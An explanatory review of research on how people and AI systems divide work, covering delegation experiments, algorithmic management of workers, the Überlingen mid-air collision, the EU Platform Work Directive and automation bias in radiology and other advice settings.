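People knew too little about their own accuracy where it mattered most, but they did know something. Among the photographs they chose to keep, they got 87% right when their certainty was 4 and only 43% right when it was 1.

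The evidence against dislike of the AI is less complete. People in the enforced group seem to have reported more certainty than the photographs warranted, and Fügener and colleagues suggest that some did so to avoid losing photographs to the AI.

A later experiment raises the same doubt. In February 2021 the researchers ran the task again with 289 people. After each photograph, half of them saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one. This feedback made no difference to accuracy or delegation. Participants scored only about 54%, which the researchers attribute to carelessness during the pandemic. Participants could have scored 77% by delegating every photograph, yet half of them delegated no more than one in 100.

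Weak metaknowledge better explains why people delegated the wrong photographs than why they delegated so few. They may have delegated so few because they greatly overrated their own accuracy, which is also a failure of metaknowledge, or because they wanted to do the job they had signed up for.

The AI's advantage held when the researchers made the task harder by reducing the resolution of the photographs. The classifier's accuracy fell from 77% to 54%, and people working alone got 48% right. An AI that delegated whenever its score was below 0.5 would have reached about 63%. The researchers picked this threshold after seeing the results, but almost any other threshold would also have beaten either partner working alone.

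### Helping people delegate

If people delegate badly because they misjudge themselves and their partner, better information should help. In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) asked 240 people to judge whether someone in the United States earned more than $50,000 a year, based on the person's age, education, occupation and working hours. Each participant saw 12 cases and decided which to delegate to an AI.

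One group could look up how income varied with each characteristic, for instance how many people in a given occupation earned more than $50,000. A second group could look up how accurate the AI was for people with each characteristic. A third group could look up both, and a control group could look up neither.

Only the combination of income and accuracy information clearly helped, raising the team's accuracy by 7.2 percentage points over the control group. The gains from income information alone (1.7 points) and accuracy information alone (2.5 points) could each be due to chance. People with both kinds of information did not delegate significantly more cases than the control group, so they seem to have chosen better cases to delegate. Some of the gain may also have come from better answers to the cases they kept.

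Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people have to judge both themselves and the AI to choose between them. The income figures help people judge their own chances, and the accuracy figures help them judge the AI's. This explanation is plausible and fits the first group of results, but the 7.2-point gain is less than one extra correct answer out of 12. Participants with both kinds of information also reported more mental effort. Someone who sorts hundreds of cases a day might stop looking at the figures.

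People who feel they are good at delegating still need this information. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), a small study, people who were more comfortable delegating to AI were much more confident in the result, but graders found their work no more valid or complete than anyone else's.

These judgements may matter more as people delegate longer jobs. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) points out that users have fewer chances to step in when a system works alone for longer, so more depends on the first instructions and the final check.

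### An AI that learns what people are good at

The classifier in Fügener and colleagues' study had a measure of its own uncertainty but no information about which photographs people found easy. A method called learning to defer adds this information. Developers train the AI on people's answers as well as the correct ones, so that it can estimate for each item whether a person is more likely to be right than the AI is.

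Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such an AI with 196 people, using deliberately distorted photographs. Two groups received photographs that the AI had delegated, and the researchers told only one of these groups about the delegation. A control group received randomly selected photographs.

Both delegation groups were more accurate than the control group and more satisfied with the task. The teams also outperformed people and the AI working alone. Whether people knew about the delegation made no difference. Hemmer and colleagues attribute the gains in accuracy and satisfaction to greater self-efficacy, people's confidence that they could do the task.

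The AI gave these people photographs it predicted they would identify well, while the control group received no such selection. The selection did not make people better at identifying any particular photograph, but succeeding more often probably made the work more pleasant. This is a real benefit, and unlike the 2018 result, it comes from people who worked on the selected photographs. But we can infer little from it about how people respond when a machine assigns their work for months and their pay or job may depend on it.

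### The same idea with a newer model

Image classifiers of 2018 produced one label and one score. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried a similar division of work with GPT-5-mini, a small language model OpenAI released in 2025. They gave the model questions on science, facts, long documents and detecting deception, and collected answers from more than 420 members of the public.

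On the 952 test questions, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority answer from people was right 49.9% of the time. Xu and colleagues then used the person's answer when the model's confidence was low, and in some versions only when the person's confidence was also high enough. The best version scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from no gain.

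People were right where the model was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, compared with about 13% of the photographs in 2018. Gaining those 8.9 points would still have been useful, but the method captured less than a twentieth of them. The larger problem was that the model was about as confident when wrong as when right. In the tests of deception, its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

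This is the opposite of what Fügener and colleagues' results might suggest. Their AI delegated well because it had good metaknowledge, which a more capable system does not necessarily have. But the participants were not experts, and specialists might have corrected more of the model's errors in science. GPT-5-mini is also well behind the strongest models of late 2026. Stronger models will leave fewer errors for members of the public to correct, though they may be better at recognising their remaining errors.

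Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each of the hardest questions into smaller ones, about nine on average, and giving people the parts the model was unsure about. This raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents and by 10 points on factual searches. It lowered their accuracy by about 42 points on graduate-level science questions and did not help them detect deception. Each kind had at most about 30 questions, so the exact figures are unreliable.

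The failure on deception is the most interesting because its cause is clear. The model was given a conversation about gardening and asked whether an AI in it was behaving suspiciously, but it produced smaller questions about gardening. No one was assigned the question of whether the AI was behaving suspiciously, since answering it depends on the conversation as a whole. Johnson and colleagues' objection to allocation applies here because the task could not be divided into separate parts.

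### Who should decide

If accuracy is the only goal, the party that can better judge what it does and doesn't know should delegate. In 2018 that was the AI. With GPT-5-mini it is hard to say, because Xu and colleagues did not let people choose which questions to delegate.

Task allocation depends on more than accuracy. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Can Humans Work With Artificial Intelligence?* (2019) argues that AI delegation may be unacceptable for critical medical decisions and perhaps legal ones, where culture and ethics require a human decision-maker. It also warns that if AI keeps improving while people keep delegating badly, critics may blame the people for poor results and demand that the AI decide.

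Letting an AI choose which cases to pass to people also lets it make the final decision on all the others. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the combined system used the model's answer for at least 93% of questions. A hospital that lets software pick the scans for its doctors to read has decided that no doctor will read the rest. That may be a good decision, but the hospital should make it openly and check a random sample of the scans the software kept.

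### Dividing up a shared piece of work

In much everyday work with AI, the person and the AI work out who does what as they go along, without a list of separate tasks to divide, and they may never decide on the allocation explicitly. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) analysed 249,834 real conversations and found that people mostly kept the lead, although they did bring consequential and hard-to-reverse work to the AI. Conversations about high-stakes tasks were nearly twice as long as those about the most trivial ones.

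In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) recorded this process in detail. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an AI agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each pair had 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Both partners could write text, choose or generate images and send messages, but the agent could not submit the finished advertisement.

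People randomly assigned an AI partner produced 50% more advertisements per person than those assigned a human partner. Independent raters scored their text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale but their images 0.14 points lower. When the researchers ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, the two kinds of team did equally well overall.

Ju and Aral measured delegation as the share of the text that the partner wrote. The average is 50% in human pairs by definition, and it was 58% for people working with the AI. People adjusted how much they delegated as they worked. The AI's share was 6.6 percentage points higher around when someone praised its work, whereas praise between human partners had no clear effect. People may have been discovering what the AI did well and giving it more of that work.

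Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more tended to produce better text but not clearly better images. The association with text was modest, since a person who let the AI write everything would score about 0.3 points higher than one who let it write nothing. People who delegated more also produced fewer advertisements, and their text was closer to the typical text from teams with an AI.

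The randomised results give some support for delegating writing to the AI and having people choose the images, since images were worse in teams with an AI. The delegation results do not support this division, because Ju and Aral counted only text, so someone who delegated every image but wrote every word would count as delegating nothing. People also chose how much to delegate, so those who delegated more may have differed in other ways, such as how engaged they were. To find out which parts of the job people should keep, researchers would have to divide the work at random, with the AI choosing the images in some teams and the person choosing them in others.

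## Machines that assign work and give orders to people

Software that allocates tasks can also tell people when to start, rate how well they did, and decide whether they get more work. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, calls this algorithmic management. MindLounge's *Is the algorithm your boss?* (2026) reports that the OECD defines it as using software, including AI, to automate some or all of what managers used to do, such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work.

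### Tasks, roles and penalties

A warehouse system can assign a worker a task, such as fetching one parcel, or a role, such as checking everyone else's parcels for the next month. Checking is a role because it gives her ongoing duties and some power over her colleagues. A role usually matters more to the person because it affects what they learn, whom they talk to and what others can blame them for.

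Software can also create a role that nobody decided on. In *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026), a crew member at a multinational chain said the scheduling software always put the same colleague at the bar. The crew member suspected that it based this on speed, but he had no way to find out. Repeated over many shifts, the task became a role, which is hard to object to because no single decision created it.

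The wording of an instruction is a poor guide to how binding it is. A navigation app phrases its directions as commands, but a driver who ignores them just gets a new route. Ride-hailing drivers may lose future work if they decline a fare, even though the app's offer sounds like a suggestion.

| | The person can ignore it | Pay, ratings or discipline depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | A navigation app tells a driver to turn left | A ride-hailing app offers a fare, and refusing can lower the driver's rating |
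| Role | A study app names one student as the group's note-taker | Scheduling software keeps putting the same employee at the bar |

In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against the delivery company Deliveroo, whose system penalised riders who missed work by cutting their access to shifts, even if they had been sick or on strike, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Riders could stay at home without disobeying any order, but doing so reduced their access to later shifts.

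### A robot in charge of the schedule

In *Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015) tested how much say people want in scheduling when a robot can do it. Each team had three members. The participant led the team and could both fetch kits of Lego parts and build them. The co-leader, a wheeled robot called PR2, could only fetch kits. An experimenter played an assistant who could do both jobs but did not help plan.

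The team had to assemble a Lego model from eight kits. For each kit, one member went to an inspection station, checked the parts and carried them to the building area, where one of the two people put them together. The team had two inspection stations and two building stations, and only one member could use each station at a time. The team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

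The 24 participants, whom the researchers recruited around a university campus, tried three ways of sharing authority, in varying order:

- The participant assigned every task.
- The participant chose their own tasks, and the robot divided the rest between itself and the assistant.
- The robot assigned every task.

In all three versions, the robot decided the order of the tasks and told people by text message when they could start. Even participants who assigned every task therefore took orders from the robot about timing. The robot's scheduling program first balanced the workload across the team, then looked for a workable order. It repeated this for 25 different divisions of the work and kept the best schedule.

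| Who assigned the tasks | Average planning time | Average assembly time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 seconds | 582 seconds | 897 seconds |
| Participant and robot | 108 seconds | 564 seconds | 672 seconds |
| Robot | 30 seconds | 520 seconds | 550 seconds |

Teams were fastest when the robot assigned all the work, but most of the time saved was in planning. Participants planned on paper and did each kind of planning only once, so practice would probably have narrowed the gap. The assembly itself was about 11% faster than when participants assigned the work.

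Participants said they would be most willing to work with the robot again if it assigned all the tasks, and least willing if they had to assign them all themselves. Gombolay and colleagues had expected people to like sharing the decision best. One participant called planning for three "a headache", but another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers". A few suggested that the robot assign the tasks and let people override it, which would have been worth testing as a fourth version.

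When participants chose their own tasks, they took on 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them. The researchers connect this to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. But participants could see everyone's expected times, so they may instead have enjoyed building, or been reluctant to wait for a robot that took two minutes to fetch a kit.

In a second experiment, a person replaced the robot as co-leader. This person could only fetch, worked at the robot's pace and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same program produced the schedule. Although the person did the same job as the robot, participants agreed more strongly that the human co-leader liked, appreciated and understood them, and that they and the co-leader trusted and respected each other. They also considered the human more necessary to the task.

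People were thus happy to let the robot allocate the work, but they valued a human teammate more. Having authority over the schedule improved opinions of the robot more than opinions of the human. Gombolay and colleagues conclude that designers should give robots as much autonomy as possible to coordinate a team, which is too strong a claim for these results. The researchers ran the human-only teams after the first experiment, so they did not randomly assign participants to a robot or a human co-leader. Also, the robot assigned only tasks, not roles, since the experimenters had already decided who would lead and who would fetch.

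### Why managed workers may react differently

The participants were students and young professionals whose jobs were not at risk, and each spent one 90-minute session with the team. Gombolay and colleagues acknowledge that factory workers might feel differently after years of such work. A more efficient schedule also had no downside for the participants, but in a factory the employer may fill the time saved with more work.

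People's opinions of an AI manager also depend on what they get from it. *Visual Anthropomorphism Shifts Evaluations of Gendered AI Managers* (Han, Cui and Yasseri, 2026) reports two experiments. In the first, 1,157 people solved an online puzzle in groups. The researchers told them that an AI manager would pick the best player for a 50 pence bonus, but actually chose the winner at random. Winners rated the manager as fairer, more trustworthy and more competent than losers did, and were more willing to work with it.

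The bonus explained only about 5% to 8% of the variation in these ratings, but that was more than the description of the manager as capable or hesitant explained. Describing the manager as capable improved ratings mainly among people who had missed out on the bonus. Gombolay's robot never gave anyone such bad news, but a workplace scheduling system regularly does, when it gives someone the late shift or a colleague the better-paid job.

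### Assistant, arbiter and manager

Lee and colleagues interviewed 16 workers in the United States about software they had used for at least three months. They distinguish three positions that the software held:

- **Assistant:** Software suggested diagnoses or flagged anomalies for six doctors, who made the final decision.
- **Arbiter:** Software approved or refused loans, and five bank employees had to explain the result to customers.
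- **Manager:** Software set the expected course of action for five people, including two crew members at chains and a recruiting director.

The bank employees had to answer for decisions they had not made and often could not explain. Two branch managers described customers whose bankruptcies had followed natural disasters or problems with medical insurance. They thought the software had missed these circumstances, but they had little ability to add them. Lee and colleagues call this an "accountability-authority asymmetry", because the software now makes the decision but the employee still has to justify it.

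Lee and colleagues counted software as a manager if the employer expected people to follow it and to justify any decision not to. Some of this software only made recommendations. The recruiting director said his team usually accepted the recommendation, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. Such a recommendation is close to an order because people can accept it without effort but must defend a refusal to their colleagues.

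Workers resisted quietly. The crew member who asked about the bar said that when someone came to check whether staff were following the system, staff complied for a while and then went back to working as they liked. They seem to have followed the software's orders mainly because a person enforced them. Lee and colleagues also cite research on warehouse workers who undermined the measurements of their work while appearing to comply.

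A supply chain analyst complained that people who ignored the output "[break] everything for everyone else". He and the crew member may both have been right, since staff saw their own station and the analyst saw the work that depended on it. If the schedule showed who was waiting for each task, staff could tell a harmless change from a damaging one.

The crew member also missed talking to managers and colleagues. Human managers had answered questions and negotiated exceptions, so staff could influence the people who directed them. After the software took over scheduling, staff had fewer ways to influence the direction they received.

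Five managed workers are too few to show how common any of this is, and the study did not measure productivity or stress.

The penalties are clearer in platform work, where people find jobs through an app. Writing for the campaign group Human Rights Watch, Simet and Bacciarelli report that nearly a third of the platform workers it surveyed in Texas said an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once. Nearly half of these workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. In the group's research across a dozen countries, drivers said they had accepted rides they thought unsafe because refusing could lower their ratings and endanger their accounts.

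These are workers' own accounts, gathered by an organisation that campaigns for stronger rules, and Simet and Bacciarelli do not give the size of the Texas sample. But the accounts point to a problem that a company could miss in its own data, because an accepted ride looks the same in the records whether the driver wanted it or was afraid to refuse.

### What an AI manager would do

The software in these workplaces mostly handled one part of a manager's job. In *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams*, Masters, Vellanki and colleagues (2025) propose a "Manager Agent" that would handle nearly the whole job. Given a broad goal, the agent would break it into tasks, assign them to people and AI systems, monitor progress, change the plan when necessary, and report to the person who set the goal. The agent could also adjust workers' roles when it changes the plan.

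In one example, someone asks for an updated quarterly report for a client. The agent creates a chain of tasks and assigns each to a suitable worker. When the client-specific part fails a check, the agent stops the work and decides how to finish it. The person who asked for the report is "on the loop", meaning they set the objectives and monitor progress but leave moment-to-moment decisions to the agent.

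Masters and colleagues describe this mathematically as a game in which each party sees only part of the situation and may have its own aims. The manager can inspect work, create or remove tasks, assign them and send messages. The workers can use their tools and ask for missing information. Workers in the model may put their own tasks ahead of the team's goal, but the description of what they can do does not mention declining an assignment. In a team built exactly to this description, direction would pass mostly from the manager to the workers.

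Masters and colleagues tested managers based on GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 20 simulated projects. The managers struggled to finish the work, respect the constraints and keep the time short all at once. Much stronger models now exist and would probably do better. But even success in a simulator wouldn't show how people respond to such a manager. Lee and colleagues cite a study in which workers accepted AI agents that added to their managers' communication but not ones that replaced it.

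### Two opposite orders over Überlingen

A company that adds an AI manager will usually keep some human ones, so workers may receive conflicting orders. Aviation has had to deal with this problem with lives at stake. On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby traffic. If a collision looks likely, the two systems coordinate to order one crew to climb and the other to descend.

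The sequence for the Boeing comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, the German accident investigators. The Tupolev's times are calculated from intervals that FlightGlobal journalist Learmount took from the same investigation.

| Time (UTC) | Boeing 757 | Tupolev 154 |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns of nearby traffic | TCAS warns of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | | The controller tells the crew to descend quickly |
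| 21:34:56 | TCAS orders a descent, and the crew begin one about two seconds later | TCAS orders a climb, but the crew continue to descend |
| 21:35:03 | | The controller repeats the order, and the crew acknowledge it |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS orders a faster descent | |
| 21:35:19 | The crew report their descent to the controller | |
| 21:35:24 | | TCAS orders a faster climb |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

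The cockpit recorder captured one of the Tupolev's pilots pointing out that the system was telling them to climb, and another replying that the controller was guiding them down. They had only seconds to decide, and the controller's second call may have determined their choice.

The controller did not know that his instruction contradicted a machine's order. The Tupolev's crew never told him that they had been ordered to climb, and the Boeing's crew reported their descent only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU found that he had noticed the danger too late, and that his employer had for years tolerated having one controller work alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

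BFU also blamed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS instructions published by international bodies, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines. The Boeing's crew could count on the Tupolev to climb only if both crews treated TCAS as the higher authority.

In this case, which source took precedence mattered less than whether both crews followed the same one. The Boeing had been flying level at 36,000 feet. If its crew had ignored TCAS and stayed there, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,100 feet below. If both crews had followed TCAS, one would have climbed and the other descended. Instead, the crews followed different sources, and the two orders together brought the aircraft to the same height.

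Pilots are no longer free to treat a TCAS order as advice, although its official name is still "resolution advisory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, gives a TCAS order precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, a pilot's account, the United Nations' aviation agency now also holds that crews should follow TCAS over a controller.

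The same precedence would not suit every workplace. TCAS does one narrow job, has current data and coordinates with the other aircraft. A shop's scheduling software may have no record that an employee has just hurt her back, so her supervisor should be able to overrule it. But the employer has to set this rule in advance and tell everyone, including whoever checks that staff follow the system.

### The Platform Work Directive

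The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets rules for companies that organise paid work through apps and websites. Simet and Bacciarelli estimate that about 43 million people in the EU work this way. Most of the directive's rules on automated management cover the self-employed as well as employees.

Platforms must tell people by their first working day which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. The notice must include the main factors behind a decision, how much each one counts, and the grounds for suspending an account. Platforms may not process data on workers' emotional state or private conversations, or collect data on workers when they are not working or offering to work.

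A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end someone's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and name a contact person who can discuss it. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. These rights to reasons and review do not cover some self-employed people who count as business users under another EU law.

The requirement for a human decision would mean little if that person approved whatever the software proposed, as users of coding agents tend to do. The directive partly addresses this risk by requiring platforms to employ enough people to oversee their systems, give them the training and authority to override automated decisions, and protect them from dismissal for doing so. Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how the systems affect workers, with the involvement of workers' representatives.

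Platforms may still let software assign jobs and set the pay for each one without a human decision. But they may not use it in ways that put undue pressure on workers with employee status or endanger their health. A rating system that frightens drivers into unsafe rides would be an obvious test of that rule. Platforms must also give workers a private channel to contact each other, which could restore some of the contact that the crew member missed. He would not benefit himself, even in Europe, because the directive does not count an ordinary chain that schedules its own staff as a platform.

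EU member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on the employment status of platform workers. About ten more countries had finished consultations or published plans.

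Simet and Bacciarelli report that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law by the day before the deadline. According to *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026), the upper house of Germany's parliament had called on the government to produce one and suggested that delivery platforms be required to employ their workers directly. At present, a courier can take orders from one company's app while formally employed by a subcontractor, which makes it harder to establish who is responsible for those orders.

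A directive generally gives workers no rights against a private company until their country puts it into national law, so most platform workers in the EU will have to wait. Older laws still offer some protection. In August 2026, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for using automated systems to dismiss drivers.

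## Suggestions and advice from machines

A suggestion is a proposed action or answer that the receiver is free to decline. Hughes and Habli's review showed that most AI systems studied in human-AI teams direct people through suggestions.

### When the freedom to decline is only formal

People may be free to decline a suggestion and still rarely do so. One reason is that defaults make accepting easier than declining, as when expense software fills in a category and the employee only has to press "submit". Time pressure has a stronger effect. If a radiologist has 30 seconds for each scan and a suggestion takes two minutes to check properly, she can decline it only by guessing.

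Liability can also push people to agree with a machine's advice. A doctor who overrules the software leaves a record of doing so, and she may fear having to defend that decision more than she fears going along with the software's mistake. The recruiting team that had to explain any disagreement with its software faced a mild form of this pressure.

The radiologist Thomas Dratsch told the Radiological Society of North America that people follow machines less blindly if they feel accountable for their own decisions. This probably depends on what they are accountable for. Someone who gets blamed only for overruling the software has a good reason to agree with it, so an employer would need to question staff when they accept bad advice as well as when they reject good advice.

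### The condition for good advice

Suppose software answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right, while a person alone would get 70 right. The person now sees each answer and decides whether to accept it. Rejecting a right answer loses a point, and rejecting a wrong one gains a point:

gain over the software alone = wrong suggestions rejected − right suggestions rejected

| Right suggestions accepted (of 80) | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | Final score | Result |
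|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 80 | Same as the software |
| 72 | 14 | 78 | Better than the person, worse than the software |
| 72 | 8 | 84 | Better than either |
| 40 | 10 | 50 | Worse than either |

In the second row, the person accepts 90% of the right suggestions and 70% of the wrong ones. They can tell good advice from bad to some extent, but not well enough, because they reject eight right answers to catch six errors. The team outscores the better of the two working alone only if the person accepts right advice more often than wrong advice by a wide enough margin. If the person would have scored 85 alone, even the team in the third row would fall short.

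The condition is harder to meet when a question has more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong suggestion may choose another wrong answer. It also gets harder to meet as the software improves. If the software is right 95 times out of 100, a person who rejects one in 19 of its right suggestions loses five correct answers, which is as many as they could gain by correcting every error.

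### What hundreds of experiments found

People usually fail to meet this condition. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the AI gave input and a person made the final decision, so the analysis is mostly about suggestions.

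Hedges' g expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations. By this measure, people with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The losses came from tasks where people chose between fixed options. In tasks where people created something, such as text or images, people with AI did better than the better party alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

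When people were better than the AI, combining the two beat either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
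| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per hundred bird images, but with the reviews they introduced at least four more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

The same researchers have since built a system in which AI agents find new experiments, extract the results and update the analysis. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, so the second figure rests on much less evidence.

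Explanations made no clear difference in 2024, but in the newer set people gained more when the AI gave explanations, and also when they and the AI handled different parts of the task. Neither comparison shows cause and effect, since experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways.

### Automation bias among radiologists

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested radiologists for automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of checking for oneself. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

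| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions, these rates give overall scores of about 62% for the inexperienced group and about 71% for the very experienced group. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, which only the very experienced radiologists exceeded, and only slightly.

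The experiment compared correct suggestions with incorrect ones, so it does not show how well the radiologists would have done without suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, partly because the experiment used no real AI.

Experience may offer more protection than this experiment suggests. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had marked some harmless features as aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. However, 30 readings per group is a small sample, and a false alarm about an aneurysm may be easier to dismiss than a slightly wrong rating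 on a scale.

### Five ways to give advice

Designers can change how much people defer to a machine by changing when and how it gives advice. Much depends on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The table lists the likely effects of each form of advice, though the evidence for some is limited.

| Form | What anchors the person | Effort required | Chance of catching the machine's error |
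|---|---|---|---|
| Answer shown before the person decides | The machine's answer | Little | Low, unless the person works through the case anyway |
| Answer shown afterwards | The person's own answer | A full attempt at every case | Higher, because a disagreement is easy to see |
| Critique of the person's answer | The person's own answer, weakened by the objections | A full attempt, then weighing the objections | Good if the person can tell a sound objection from a fluent one |
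| Question | Little, if the question doesn't hint at an answer | The person must work out the answer | Good if the question concerns the faulty step |
| Unprompted proposal | The machine's answer, often before the person has formed a view | Little to accept it, more to break off and check it | Low if the person is busy |

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested some of these differences. They showed people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others, to make them think first, had to either give their own answer before seeing the AI's, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The analysis covered 199 people.

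When the AI was wrong, people who immediately saw its suggestion found the right ingredient only 8% of the time, compared with 27% for those who had to think first. People with no AI found it 49% of the time on the same questions, so making people think first recovered less than half of the lost accuracy.

When questions with right and wrong suggestions are counted together, the two approaches did about equally well, at 56% and 57%. The people who had to think first caught more errors but seem to have lost about as much by rejecting good suggestions. They became more sceptical but not much better at telling good advice from bad.

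Participants also found the software more complex. Those who liked or trusted a design more tended to do worse when its suggestions were wrong, so a company that chose a design by user ratings might well choose the wrong one. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

The three ways of making people think did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that answering first is better than waiting. Answering first could do harm if it makes people cling to a mistake. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants record their own estimate and their confidence before seeing an AI's, but leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or reinforces wrong estimates. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites research in which such measures made automation bias worse.

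Seeing a machine's answer after giving their own can also change how sure people are without changing what they think. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw an AI's output and could then revise their responses. Some who changed their rating said the AI had pointed out something they had missed, while others trusted it more than themselves. Those who changed only their confidence did so mainly because they trusted the AI. A second opinion is reassuring only if the person or machine giving it could have disagreed for good reasons, and these trainees may not have looked at the image again to check.

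### Critiques, questions and proposals

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compares giving people AI advice before and after they answer for themselves. The researchers gave 70 American doctors difficult written cases and a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI model. One group consulted the AI from the start. The other group answered first, then saw the AI's answer and a comparison that listed where the two answers agreed and disagreed and critiqued both.

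Doctors who consulted the AI first scored 85%. Those who consulted it second scored 75% beforehand and 82% afterward. The difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group did better by 8.9 percentage points. The AI by itself scored 87%, higher than either group. However, the researchers planted no errors, and consulting the AI first is safest when the AI is usually right.

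The comparison depended on two independent opinions, but the doctors' answers may have influenced the AI's. Everett and colleagues had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested it did not always do so. An AI that starts from the doctor's answer is less likely to notice what the doctor overlooked. Designers could prevent this by withholding the doctor's answer until the AI has finished its own analysis.

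A machine can also ask questions and leave the person to answer them. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plan for a writing task and the draft it had produced. Before judging the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both kinds, and a control group answered neither.

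Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without adding to mental load. Combining the two kinds of question didn't help further and may have done harm. Yet participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, which is another sign that people are poor judges of what makes them careful. Assumptions probably mattered more here because a plan can be logical and still rest on a misunderstanding of the request.

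Some software makes suggestions without being asked, while the person is still working. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) tested software that listened to consultations and kept an updated list of possible diagnoses on the screen. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The right diagnosis was among their final three in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. Consultations with the software took about 11% longer. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software, and the doctors in the comparison group could not look anything up, though doing so would have helped them in a real clinic.

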